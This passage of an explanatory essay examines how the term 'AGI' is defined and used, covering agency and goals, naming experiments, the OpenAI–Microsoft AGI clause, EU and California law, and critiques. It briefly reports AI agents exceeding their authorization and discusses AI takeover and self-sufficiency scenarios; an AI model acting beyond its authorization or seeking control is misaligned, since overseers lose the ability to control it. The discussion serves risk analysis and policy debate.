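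This reply removes the ambiguity by using one meaning of "goal-directed" throughout. But even a thermostat is goal-directed in this sense, so the argument now depends on how hard the objective is. A new route to an objective also isn't always dangerous. The protein program AlphaFold succeeded without seizing resources or manipulating anyone. The reply is much stronger for objectives that require action in the world than for those that only need a correct answer. Preventing all diseases, for example, would require changing what billions of people do. Jenner and Treutlein concede that, for now, they rely on intuition to judge which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous.

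### Denying goals and assuming them

The association with agency also makes it easy to dismiss the risk too quickly. A system can be dangerous if it keeps choosing actions that lead to a harmful outcome, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that help it win without feeling anything about winning. The argument that AGI would be dangerous only if it wanted something, and is therefore harmless because machines don't want anything, uses "want" in two senses. It shifts from "want" as pursuing an outcome to "want" as having felt desires, which machines may lack.

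Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense". He says it is easy to produce systems that develop goals nobody gave them. He thinks this is rare in popular models because developers train it out of them, and that they could just as easily train it in. He gives no example in that passage. Even without goals of its own, a system can pursue one that a user supplies.

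The dismissal also leaves out the goals of the people who use AI. The imagined program that designs deadly viruses has no goals of its own, but it would still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorization when people had not agreed that they were AGI, so it would be a mistake to postpone precautions until people agree on the label.

It is a mistake to assume that a system has goals because someone has called it an AGI. Someone who hears Greg Brockman announce an "AGI era" may picture GPT-6 Astra making plans for its own future. Astra can act autonomously, but the evidence for that is in OpenAI's safety documents, not in Brockman's announcement.

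Even a careful writer can slip between the two meanings. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills. This definition doesn't mention autonomy, but he later adds that full AGI does these things "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". He also writes that the superhuman general-purpose AI companies are pursuing would "by its very nature" have goals and agency. That claim is true by definition if AGI includes autonomy, but it needs an argument if AGI is only a level of competence.

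Aguirre supplies part of that argument. In March 2025 he acknowledges that autonomy lags behind other abilities, and says that the major companies are putting vast resources into autonomous systems. But he cites Metaculus forecasts to show that AGI may be close, and those forecasts are about systems that can pass a fixed list of tests. None of the tests measures whether a system could run a company without supervision, so the forecasts support his view of competence much better than his view of autonomy.

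### Minds and souls

For some people, "AGI" now suggests an inner life as well as goals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2023 that language models were already general, told Scientific American in September 2026 that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Others, he said, use it to ask "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, which reports the remark, begins with HAL 9000 and Skynet, two film machines that turn against people. Musser lists the dates they supposedly came to life alongside the release date of Astra.

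The confusion predates Astra, since Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as having worries and feelings in 2007, although Gubrud had set consciousness aside in 1997. Agüera y Arcas himself distinguishes generality from level of intelligence, and we can't infer from either whether a system has experiences.

Aguirre says that a system could be autonomous, general and intelligent without being sentient. He gives a 90% chance that combining today's models with known techniques would be enough to reach human-level agency, and an 85% chance that human-level sentience would require new techniques. These are one physicist's guesses, and he considers it very difficult even to determine whether a system is sentient. But if he is roughly right, someone who waits for signs of sentience before worrying about AI agents could still be waiting long after capable agents exist.

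The confusion can also make people too quick to believe that a machine has a mind. If "AGI" suggests consciousness, a company that announces AGI may seem to be announcing a new being with interests of its own. Whether a machine has such interests is a serious question, but researchers can't settle it by measuring how well the machine does mathematics or uses a computer.

### Limits on the overlap

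The definition of AGI matters a great deal in policy because it determines which systems a ban would cover. A system that only answered doctors' questions, if it answered them well enough, would be outlawed if the ban defined AGI as human-level competence but allowed if the ban defined it as a competent agent.

Aguirre avoids this problem by splitting the term into three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He reads the letters A-G-I as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and says the danger is greatest when all three are high. He argues that only humans currently combine them, so a system that also did could replace people entirely instead of helping them.

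A system with only one or two of the three properties of intelligence, generality and autonomy could still be very useful. A program that finds promising drugs may be highly intelligent without being general or autonomous. A medical adviser could be intelligent and general without being autonomous if a doctor decided what to do with its answers. A self-driving car can act on its own and drive well, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as accounting. Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, powerful systems that people can control, and to combine them into larger systems under human oversight.

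His proposed rules have four parts:

- Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI, and others could verify the figures.
- Governments would set hard caps on that computation, through laws and through security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they hadn't been careless. More limited systems could be exempt.
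- The most capable and dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before development and release, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He also expects lasting control would eventually require international agreements.

The liability rule fits his definition well, because a developer could avoid it by keeping any one of the three properties low. The caps fit less well, because the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show whether the model will act alone. A cap could therefore block a very capable adviser, the kind of tool he wants developers to build, while allowing a smaller model that acts without supervision.

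A more serious objection is that autonomy is easy to add, as Aguirre recognises. If customers could turn a permitted advisory system into an agent, the rules would have to cover customers as well as developers.

Jenner and Treutlein also apply their argument to the combined system of an adviser and the people who follow its advice, so keeping a person in charge may give little protection. The overlap does not include narrow systems such as the virus designer, so Aguirre's lighter rules for specialised systems would have to deal with them.

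Branwen's economic argument raises a different problem, since companies that let AI act alone would have lower costs than those that check every decision. Grace gives some reason to think the disadvantage of doing without agents would be bearable. She says the fair comparison is between an AI agent and a person with the best available tools. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using image generators.

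She expects agents to keep an advantage in quick, small tasks, where stopping to use a tool takes too long. The delay hardly matters for a large decision, such as a major investment. If this is right, Aguirre's limits would hinder advanced science only a little, but they would be a much greater hindrance in work such as answering thousands of customers a minute.

### What a name does to a reader

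All this assumes that names influence people, which researchers can test. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, one of ten names for a system and no further description. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system had a mind of its own, intentions, desires, free will and similar human qualities. They also rated how competent it sounded.

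In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a human manager or a system with one of six names made a decision about a worker called Chris. In one version, the decision-maker assigned Chris a machine part to check in a factory. In the other, it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Participants rated their trust in the decision-maker from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

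| Name | Human qualities (1–5) | Competence (1–5) | Trust to judge Chris (1–7) | Trust to assign his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
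| Human manager | not asked | not asked | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People attributed more human qualities to "artificial intelligence" than to a "computer program", although they thought the two about equally competent. This is some evidence that a name can suggest a mind without suggesting greater ability. But the effect was modest. Even "artificial intelligence" averaged below 3, the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards saying that it had no such qualities. A "decision support system", tested only in the first experiment, scored almost as high, at 2.33, so the effect isn't limited to futuristic names.

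No name made people more trusting for every task. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other system to judge Chris's performance, but less than any other to assign his work. The name made no significant difference when participants compared the system with a person on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may lead people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

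Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whole articles and found much less effect. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version of the language-model text says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaces this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them".

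Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace workers. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, so one reading session could change some opinions.

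The two sets of results are compatible if a name matters most when people know little else about a system. Langer and colleagues gave participants a name and at most a few sentences, whereas Hou and colleagues gave theirs several pages of explanation. Claims that AGI has arrived often come with little explanation, as in the first study. Jensen Huang, for example, announced it without a definition. However, one reading session can't show how years of hearing the term would affect people.

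No published experiment appears to have varied the label "AGI" itself. The closest evidence is in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which reports when US adults expected three kinds of AI to arrive. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The typical respondent therefore didn't treat AGI as another name for either. But the three terms refer to different thresholds, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a name.

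A proper test would describe the same system to everyone, perhaps a model that translates contracts and answers legal questions but takes no action. Some participants would read that it is an AGI, others that it is a human-level AI, and others that it is a general-purpose AI. They would all then say whether it has goals, is conscious, and would try to stop someone from turning it off. If the AGI group said yes more often, the difference would be due to the name alone.

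## The word in companies, contracts and law

Goertzel wanted a name that researchers with different methods could share without first agreeing on a definition. That looseness also suits a company that needs money and staff. OpenAI made AGI its stated purpose in its 2018 charter, and the next year it had to explain why it was taking Microsoft's money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which made AGI the point in its business plan after which the licences would stop.

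Companies can work towards AGI without defining it exactly. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out the autonomy and the "most economically valuable work" in its charter, and the chess computer Deep Blue would meet the description if outperforming humans at chess were enough. Hanna and Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

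A company with a goal as vague as AGI can attract people who would disagree about a precise one. An investor may picture software that replaces office staff, while a biologist may picture a tireless colleague. The company can also change its plans without abandoning the goal, and outsiders will find it hard to show that it has failed.

### Leaders who avoid the word

Some heads of these companies now say they dislike the term. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC in 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. Earlier that year Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for his industry to award itself an AGI milestone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasts these remarks with the contract the two companies announced that October, which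 made large payments depend on AGI.

OpenAI had explained its change of mind in March 2025. It used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If ability grows this gradually, any threshold for AGI is partly arbitrary. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a target of March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher. They said they would define that goal instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The Decoder objects that this lets Altman choose whatever goal he likes. But a dated goal in one profession is easier to check than AGI, provided OpenAI publishes the definition before announcing success.

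Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoided the term in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it imprecise and complaining of its "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This definition is somewhat less vague because it explicitly requires breadth, very high ability and autonomy together. It also includes the number of copies, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

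Other leaders have moved on to "superintelligence". Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal superintelligence, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called superintelligence an "anti-goal". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to set joint limits on superintelligence and raise them only once new safeguards were in place. To apply such a limit, someone would have to measure how far a system exceeds people, which means choosing the tasks and the people to compare it with. The same choices already make "human-level" hard to apply.

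### A definition with money attached

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition because their contract gave AGI a legal effect. Their 2019 agreement, made public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

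The contract uses the charter's definition but changes "systems" to "a system". On a strict reading, a thousand specialised programs that together did most paid work would meet the charter's definition but not the contract's. Neither text lists the work, specifies which people to compare against or gives a figure for "most".

OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point, according to a page on OpenAI's structure quoted by Fortune (2024). This clause makes sense for a non-profit that takes an investor's money but does not want the investor to own a technology the non-profit considers momentous. Musk recalled a similar idea in court in April 2026, saying that OpenAI's for-profit arm was supposed to have capped profits and to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", as The Philadelphia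 Inquirer (2026) reported.

Under the contract, OpenAI's board would judge whether the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain if it had. The more valuable OpenAI's models became, the more money it could save by declaring AGI, and the definition was loose enough for the board to defend an early declaration. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, was reportedly worried about this (Fortune, 2025).

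In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a firmer definition of AGI in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The threshold protected Microsoft, one of those investors, because OpenAI could not end the arrangement until it had technology that could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

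Accountants can measure a sum of money more easily than "most economically valuable work", though this test referred to an ability to earn profits, so the parties could still have argued over a forecast. The test is a very odd description of a machine, because breadth, level of ability and autonomy would matter only as far as customers paid for them. A program that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion without being able to write a letter. A system as versatile as any person might earn much less if rivals sold something equally good and the price collapsed. The same model could therefore qualify in one market but not in another.

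OpenAI reopened the question in 2025 because it wanted to restructure its business and needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore ask for a lot in return. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

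Several other terms of the deal still depended on AGI. Verification by the expert panel would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it, each year's delay in the panel's verdict would have given Microsoft another $5 billion. Yet The Decoder found no published criteria for the panel and no information about who would sit on it. Without a standard, the panel would have had to choose one of the many existing definitions of AGI before weighing any evidence, and that choice might have decided the case.

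The October deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Here the lawyers chose a test that engineers can apply by counting computing operations, without having to agree on what intelligence is.

The expert panel seems never to have considered a case. In late February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in a statement that doesn't mention AGI. Under these terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

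| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role for AGI in the published terms |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Only technology from before AGI | Until 2032, including later models; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Only under terms for technology from before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

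Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone. The Decoder also reported its removal, and *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), from Brazil's Exame, adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The companies have published only a summary of the new terms, so the exact wording could still include something unexpected, but declaring AGI would have little effect because payments no longer depend on technology.

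Both sides got something they valued more than the clause. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, which allowed OpenAI to sell through other cloud companies. Alex Heath, in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, concludes that more computing power was clearly worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant". Heath, who had expected the panel to lead to a nasty lawsuit, also claims that declaring AGI now means nothing. That is true of this contract, but a declaration can still affect investors, customers and politicians.

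By the time Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, such a remark could not trigger any payment or review. If OpenAI had formally declared the same thing in March, the panel would have had to examine the claim, with Microsoft's revenue at stake.

### Generality in law

Lawmakers faced a similar problem, since a rule has to specify which systems it covers. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Competently" sets some minimum level, but the definition doesn't mention AGI or compare models with people. The chatbots of 2023 and Astra therefore qualify, whether or not they count as AGI.

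Developers could not have told from the phrase "significant generality" alone which models it covered, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicator they can calculate. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion = 9.6 × 10²², just below the threshold. Training it on another 100 billion tokens would put it just above, although its range of abilities would hardly change.

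The Commission treats the number as an indication only. A model trained with ten times as much computation would still be too narrow to count if it could only transcribe speech, and a smaller model could count if it were unusually broad. Image generators can qualify because people use pictures for many purposes, even if the model can't do arithmetic. This idea of generality is much weaker than the one in debates about AGI, and it counts variety in what a model produces as well as in what it can work out.

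The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The legal test behind that presumption is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model could meet it while being worse than people at most things. The law can therefore apply long before anyone agrees that a machine has reached human level, which is an advantage if systems become dangerous in some domains first. These rules cover only general-purpose models, so a narrow program that designs viruses would probably fall outside them, however capable it was.

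California took a similar approach in its 2025 law on frontier AI. It covers models that developers train on broad data and design for "generality of output", and its main duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The word "general" is usable in this law because it is paired with a threshold that regulators can check.

The term "AGI" appears in American federal law. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include studying technologies that might lead to AGI and rival countries' progress towards it. Such a loose term causes little trouble here, because no company gains or loses a right when its system qualifies as AGI. It would be harder to write a ban or a licence using it.

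The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can cover both the European legal category of general-purpose AI and the American ambition to build AGI. It is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but *tongyong* also means "for general use", and English translators render the whole phrase as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI".

The choice of translation can change how a policy looks abroad. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translated as "AGI", the phrase suggests that China's leaders had joined a race to build machines as able as people. Translated as "general-purpose AI", it might only mean that they wanted Chinese companies to make models like ChatGPT. A month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covering computing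 power, training data, large language models and uses such as medicine and public services. That context supports the more modest reading of Beijing's measures, but it doesn't show what every member of the Politburo had in mind. Giving both translations informs readers better than choosing the more dramatic one without comment.

### What companies tell investors

Interviews are a poor guide to how seriously companies take AGI, because executives can speculate freely in them. The Motley Fool, an investment company, therefore searched the documents that companies file with the SEC, the US financial regulator. Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that 29 companies used AGI-related language about their own business between January 2023 and 14 October 2026, and that 21 of them began doing so after June 2025. Two companies used such language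 in the second quarter of 2025, and eleven did in the second quarter of 2026.

Mentions are growing fast but are still very rare. Among 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI-related language. Meta's report is weak evidence about the use of "AGI" itself, because The Motley Fool also counted "superintelligence" and two variants of it, and the passages Caporal describes from the report concern superintelligence.

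Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, but none of the 15 annual and quarterly reports that Nvidia had filed since 2023 mentions it. The term appears in Nvidia's filings only in a press release, in a quotation from the chairman of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Amazon's and AMD's filings also use it only in press releases, as part of OpenAI's standard description of its mission. Only Microsoft connected AGI with contract rights, when it reported the October 2025 deal.

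Fourteen of the 29 companies presented AGI as part of their strategy or as an opportunity, and six as a risk. Twenty used the term only in press releases or in documents offering shares or other securities, where a company has most reason to sound exciting. This fits the suspicion that AGI is partly a sales term. However, hundreds of large companies promoted AI to their shareholders without using the term. The count also excludes what OpenAI told its private investors, and the documents with the $100 billion threshold show that AGI mattered a great deal there.

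### Marketing, ideology and research goals

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that "AGI" is a vague label for a technology that is supposed to somehow bring endless abundance, and that the label helps rich companies avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They say definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever proposes them, and they cite the profit threshold as one example.

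According to Hanna and Bender, people who believe in AGI may trust a word-predicting program to fill gaps in social services or do science by itself. They may also neglect present problems because they expect a future machine to solve them. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said that we needn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American investment in data centres, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

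The Schmidt example is strong, because a promised benefit with no date is a bad reason to accept a downside now. The claim about word prediction is weaker, since models trained that way turned out broad enough for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig to call them general. One of Hanna and Bender's examples, the California governor's hope of using the technology against homelessness and traffic, concerned "AI", not AGI. The Senate removed the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, so promises of AGI did not get the ban enacted, whatever effect they had in the House.

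Huang profits if people believe that AGI has arrived. This is a reason to ask him for evidence, but a financial motive doesn't make a claim false, and it isn't evidence of what Astra can do. Several definitions of AGI come from people with no contract at stake, and some are specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposes a theory of how such promises last. Ordinary hype about a technology raises expectations for a short time and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" makes a promise so large and distant that nobody can check it now. Because investors don't know what AGI is, when it will come or what it will be worth, they fill the gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers.

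He contrasts vaguely described technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. Everyone can see that a company has failed if its promised insulin doesn't lower blood sugar, but a company that promises AGI and produces a good programming assistant can call the assistant a step toward AGI. He argues that venture capital strengthens this pattern, since venture funds look for unprofitable companies that might one day grow enormously.

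This explains why a loose term can be more useful to a fundraiser than an exact one. But some promises about AGI have dates. OpenAI will either meet or miss its target of March 2028, and forecasters have put dates on published criteria. The theory works best for companies that give neither a date nor published criteria. The paper is also theoretical and based on statements by leading promoters of AGI, so it can't show how far investors believed them, or whether they would have funded the same models under another name.

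Belsunces Gonçalves also links AGI to a political programme in which democratic regulation is obsolete and private companies should guide technology. That description fits some investors but not Aguirre, who takes AGI very seriously and wants governments to cap the computation used for it. Altman and Brockman are harder to place. They now want limits, which sounds unlike the programme, but an agreement among companies would still leave companies in charge unless governments enforced it.

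Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), object to the term from inside the research field. They describe six traps, including an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word, and what they call generality debt, in which researchers put off deciding what a system should be general for. They also warn that a goal can become dominant through money and luck more than merit, and that vague goals encourage bad science because no experiment can clearly count against them. They want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue several at once and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

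The history of the contract supports their first two worries. OpenAI and Microsoft signed the same definition in 2019, then spent years negotiating what would satisfy it. The European Commission faced a similar problem when it had to decide whether an image generator counts as general.

A defender of the goal could reply that vague aims often guide good work. Doctors have no agreed definition of health, but they have cured many diseases by working on one at a time. AGI might similarly keep researchers interested in breadth, which Goertzel feared they had forgotten, while they measure progress with specific tests. The comparison supports AGI as a loose inspiration, but it is less helpful to a research funder choosing between a program that predicts protein shapes and a model that can attempt any office task. The funder would need to know what each could do and for whom, and couldn't learn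 this from being told that one is "closer to AGI".

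## Whether to keep, split or replace the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 for dropping "AGI", though she accepts that it was once a good word. She compares the concept to a cloud of related definitions. In the early 2000s, when AI systems read postcodes or filtered spam, every definition of AGI described something far more capable, so listeners could understand roughly what a speaker meant without settling on one definition.

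Toner thinks the best systems now satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, because their abilities have developed unevenly. If AI had improved evenly, from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, it might have met most definitions at about the same time. Now one listener may take "AGI" to mean an existing chatbot with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation alone, and a third a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. Toner dates the problem to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier systems weren't.

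A defender of the word could compare AGI to the destination of a long drive, which may become vaguer as the driver gets close but is still real. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London knows where she is going, even though she may not be able to say in the suburbs whether she has arrived.

The comparison shows that a concept can have blurred edges and still have clear cases. If a system did every kind of intellectual work better than any expert, learned new work as fast as people do and ran projects alone for years, nearly everyone would call it an AGI, just as everyone agrees that Trafalgar Square is in London. But Toner's complaint is that the word no longer gives useful directions, not that AGI was never real, and a driver in the suburbs does need a street address. The comparison also assumes that everyone is going to the same place. A system might do most paid work decades before anyone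 builds a conscious one, if anyone ever does. Because people use "AGI" for both, they can agree to work towards it and only later discover that they meant different things.

Andrew Conner, in correspondence that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines people in the nineteenth century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines now dig holes far better than people do, but making clothes still takes a lot of human work. Conner therefore thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks. He still considers it meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all people at nearly all tasks, and to plan for that, even if nobody can say exactly when it happens.

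In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), the AI researcher Julian Togelius goes further and calls AGI undefinable. He asks what "everything" would mean if an AGI had to be able to do everything. This is a good objection to the most ambitious definitions, but others, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' score, specify tests that a system can fail.

### Naming the milestone

Toner's advice depends on what the speaker wants to say. Someone who only means that AI could improve a great deal can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The word "superintelligence" would also do, because she thinks it is still distant enough to point at. Someone who predicts that life will change once AGI arrives should name the ability that would cause the change. She gives four examples:

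- Fully automated AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.
- AI as adaptable as people might cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy or chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious, or has moral status for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

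These milestones could arrive in almost any order, and they require different preparations. A labour ministry should care about the second and can mostly leave the fourth to others. If the ministry were told only that "AGI is five years away", it couldn't tell whether it needed to prepare.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone. AI systems would meet it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, make chips from it and find new materials as the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks such a population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy. She considers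 this an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that is easy to miss when people talk about "AGI".

The milestone is also relevant to her interest in whether AI could take over the world, since a system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But she warns against waiting for the milestone, because AI systems might take control while still relying on people for physical work.

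It can also be unclear when a named milestone has been reached. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable. Her milestone also depends on how widely companies use AI, as well as what it can do. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI affects the economy only as people adopt it, and that adoption takes decades. Cotra doubts that adoption will be slow inside the AI industry, where she expects companies to race to automate their own supply chain. Even with this vagueness, the two sides are disagreeing about whether something will happen.

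A reader of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post supporting Toner, points out another ambiguity by asking when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, since people already had the brains for it and lacked only the surroundings, or never, because no single person alone in a room could produce a working plan. "AI that can automate AI research" is ambiguous in the same three ways. A forecaster would have to say whether the system must already be doing the research, and how much equipment and help it may have.

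The LessWrong post also disagrees with Toner about "superintelligence". It argues that developers could fairly easily scale current systems to superintelligence in fields where a computer can check the answers. If so, "superintelligence" will soon have the problem that "AGI" has now, because some systems will qualify as superintelligent in mathematics but not in management.

### Contested or only confused

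In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) discussed words such as "art" and "democracy", which people keep disputing even after they understand how their opponents use them. He thought these disputes could be genuine and reasonable even though no argument would settle them.

He explained this with an imaginary game a little like skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. The game has no points or referees. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own team the true champions and try to convert everyone else.

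People use a concept of this kind to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as doing it well. Those who use the word also know that others dispute their use, and understand roughly why.

Gallie considered the objection that the supporters may simply have confused several games, and would stop arguing if they called one "fast bowling" and another "straight bowling". He replied that they are disputing one championship if every team learned its style by imitating the same earlier team or tradition, which they all accept as a model of how to play. The philosopher Simon Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers this shared model the key to the theory, though other interpreters treat it as less important.

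*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies Gallie's idea to AGI. It finds that "intelligence" has most of the features he listed and predicts that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument. It leaves open whether the people arguing share a model.

The human mind is the obvious candidate for what definitions of AGI have in common. On that view, each definition is based on a feature of the mind that its proponents admire: its range of abilities for Hendrycks and colleagues, its quick learning for Chollet, and its self-direction for Pennachin and Goertzel. But Goertzel and Voss deliberately refused to make people the standard. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that the definitions may not compete, because they answer different questions using the same word.

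Their diagnosis seems to fit much of the dispute better than Gallie's does. Generality, level of ability and agency can vary independently in AI systems, whereas every ball bowled in Gallie's game has both speed and direction. People who disagree about whether a system is an AGI can therefore often ask about each property separately and agree on the answers. Gallie's account explains the disagreement that remains when a company wants credit for having built AGI and its critics refuse to give it.

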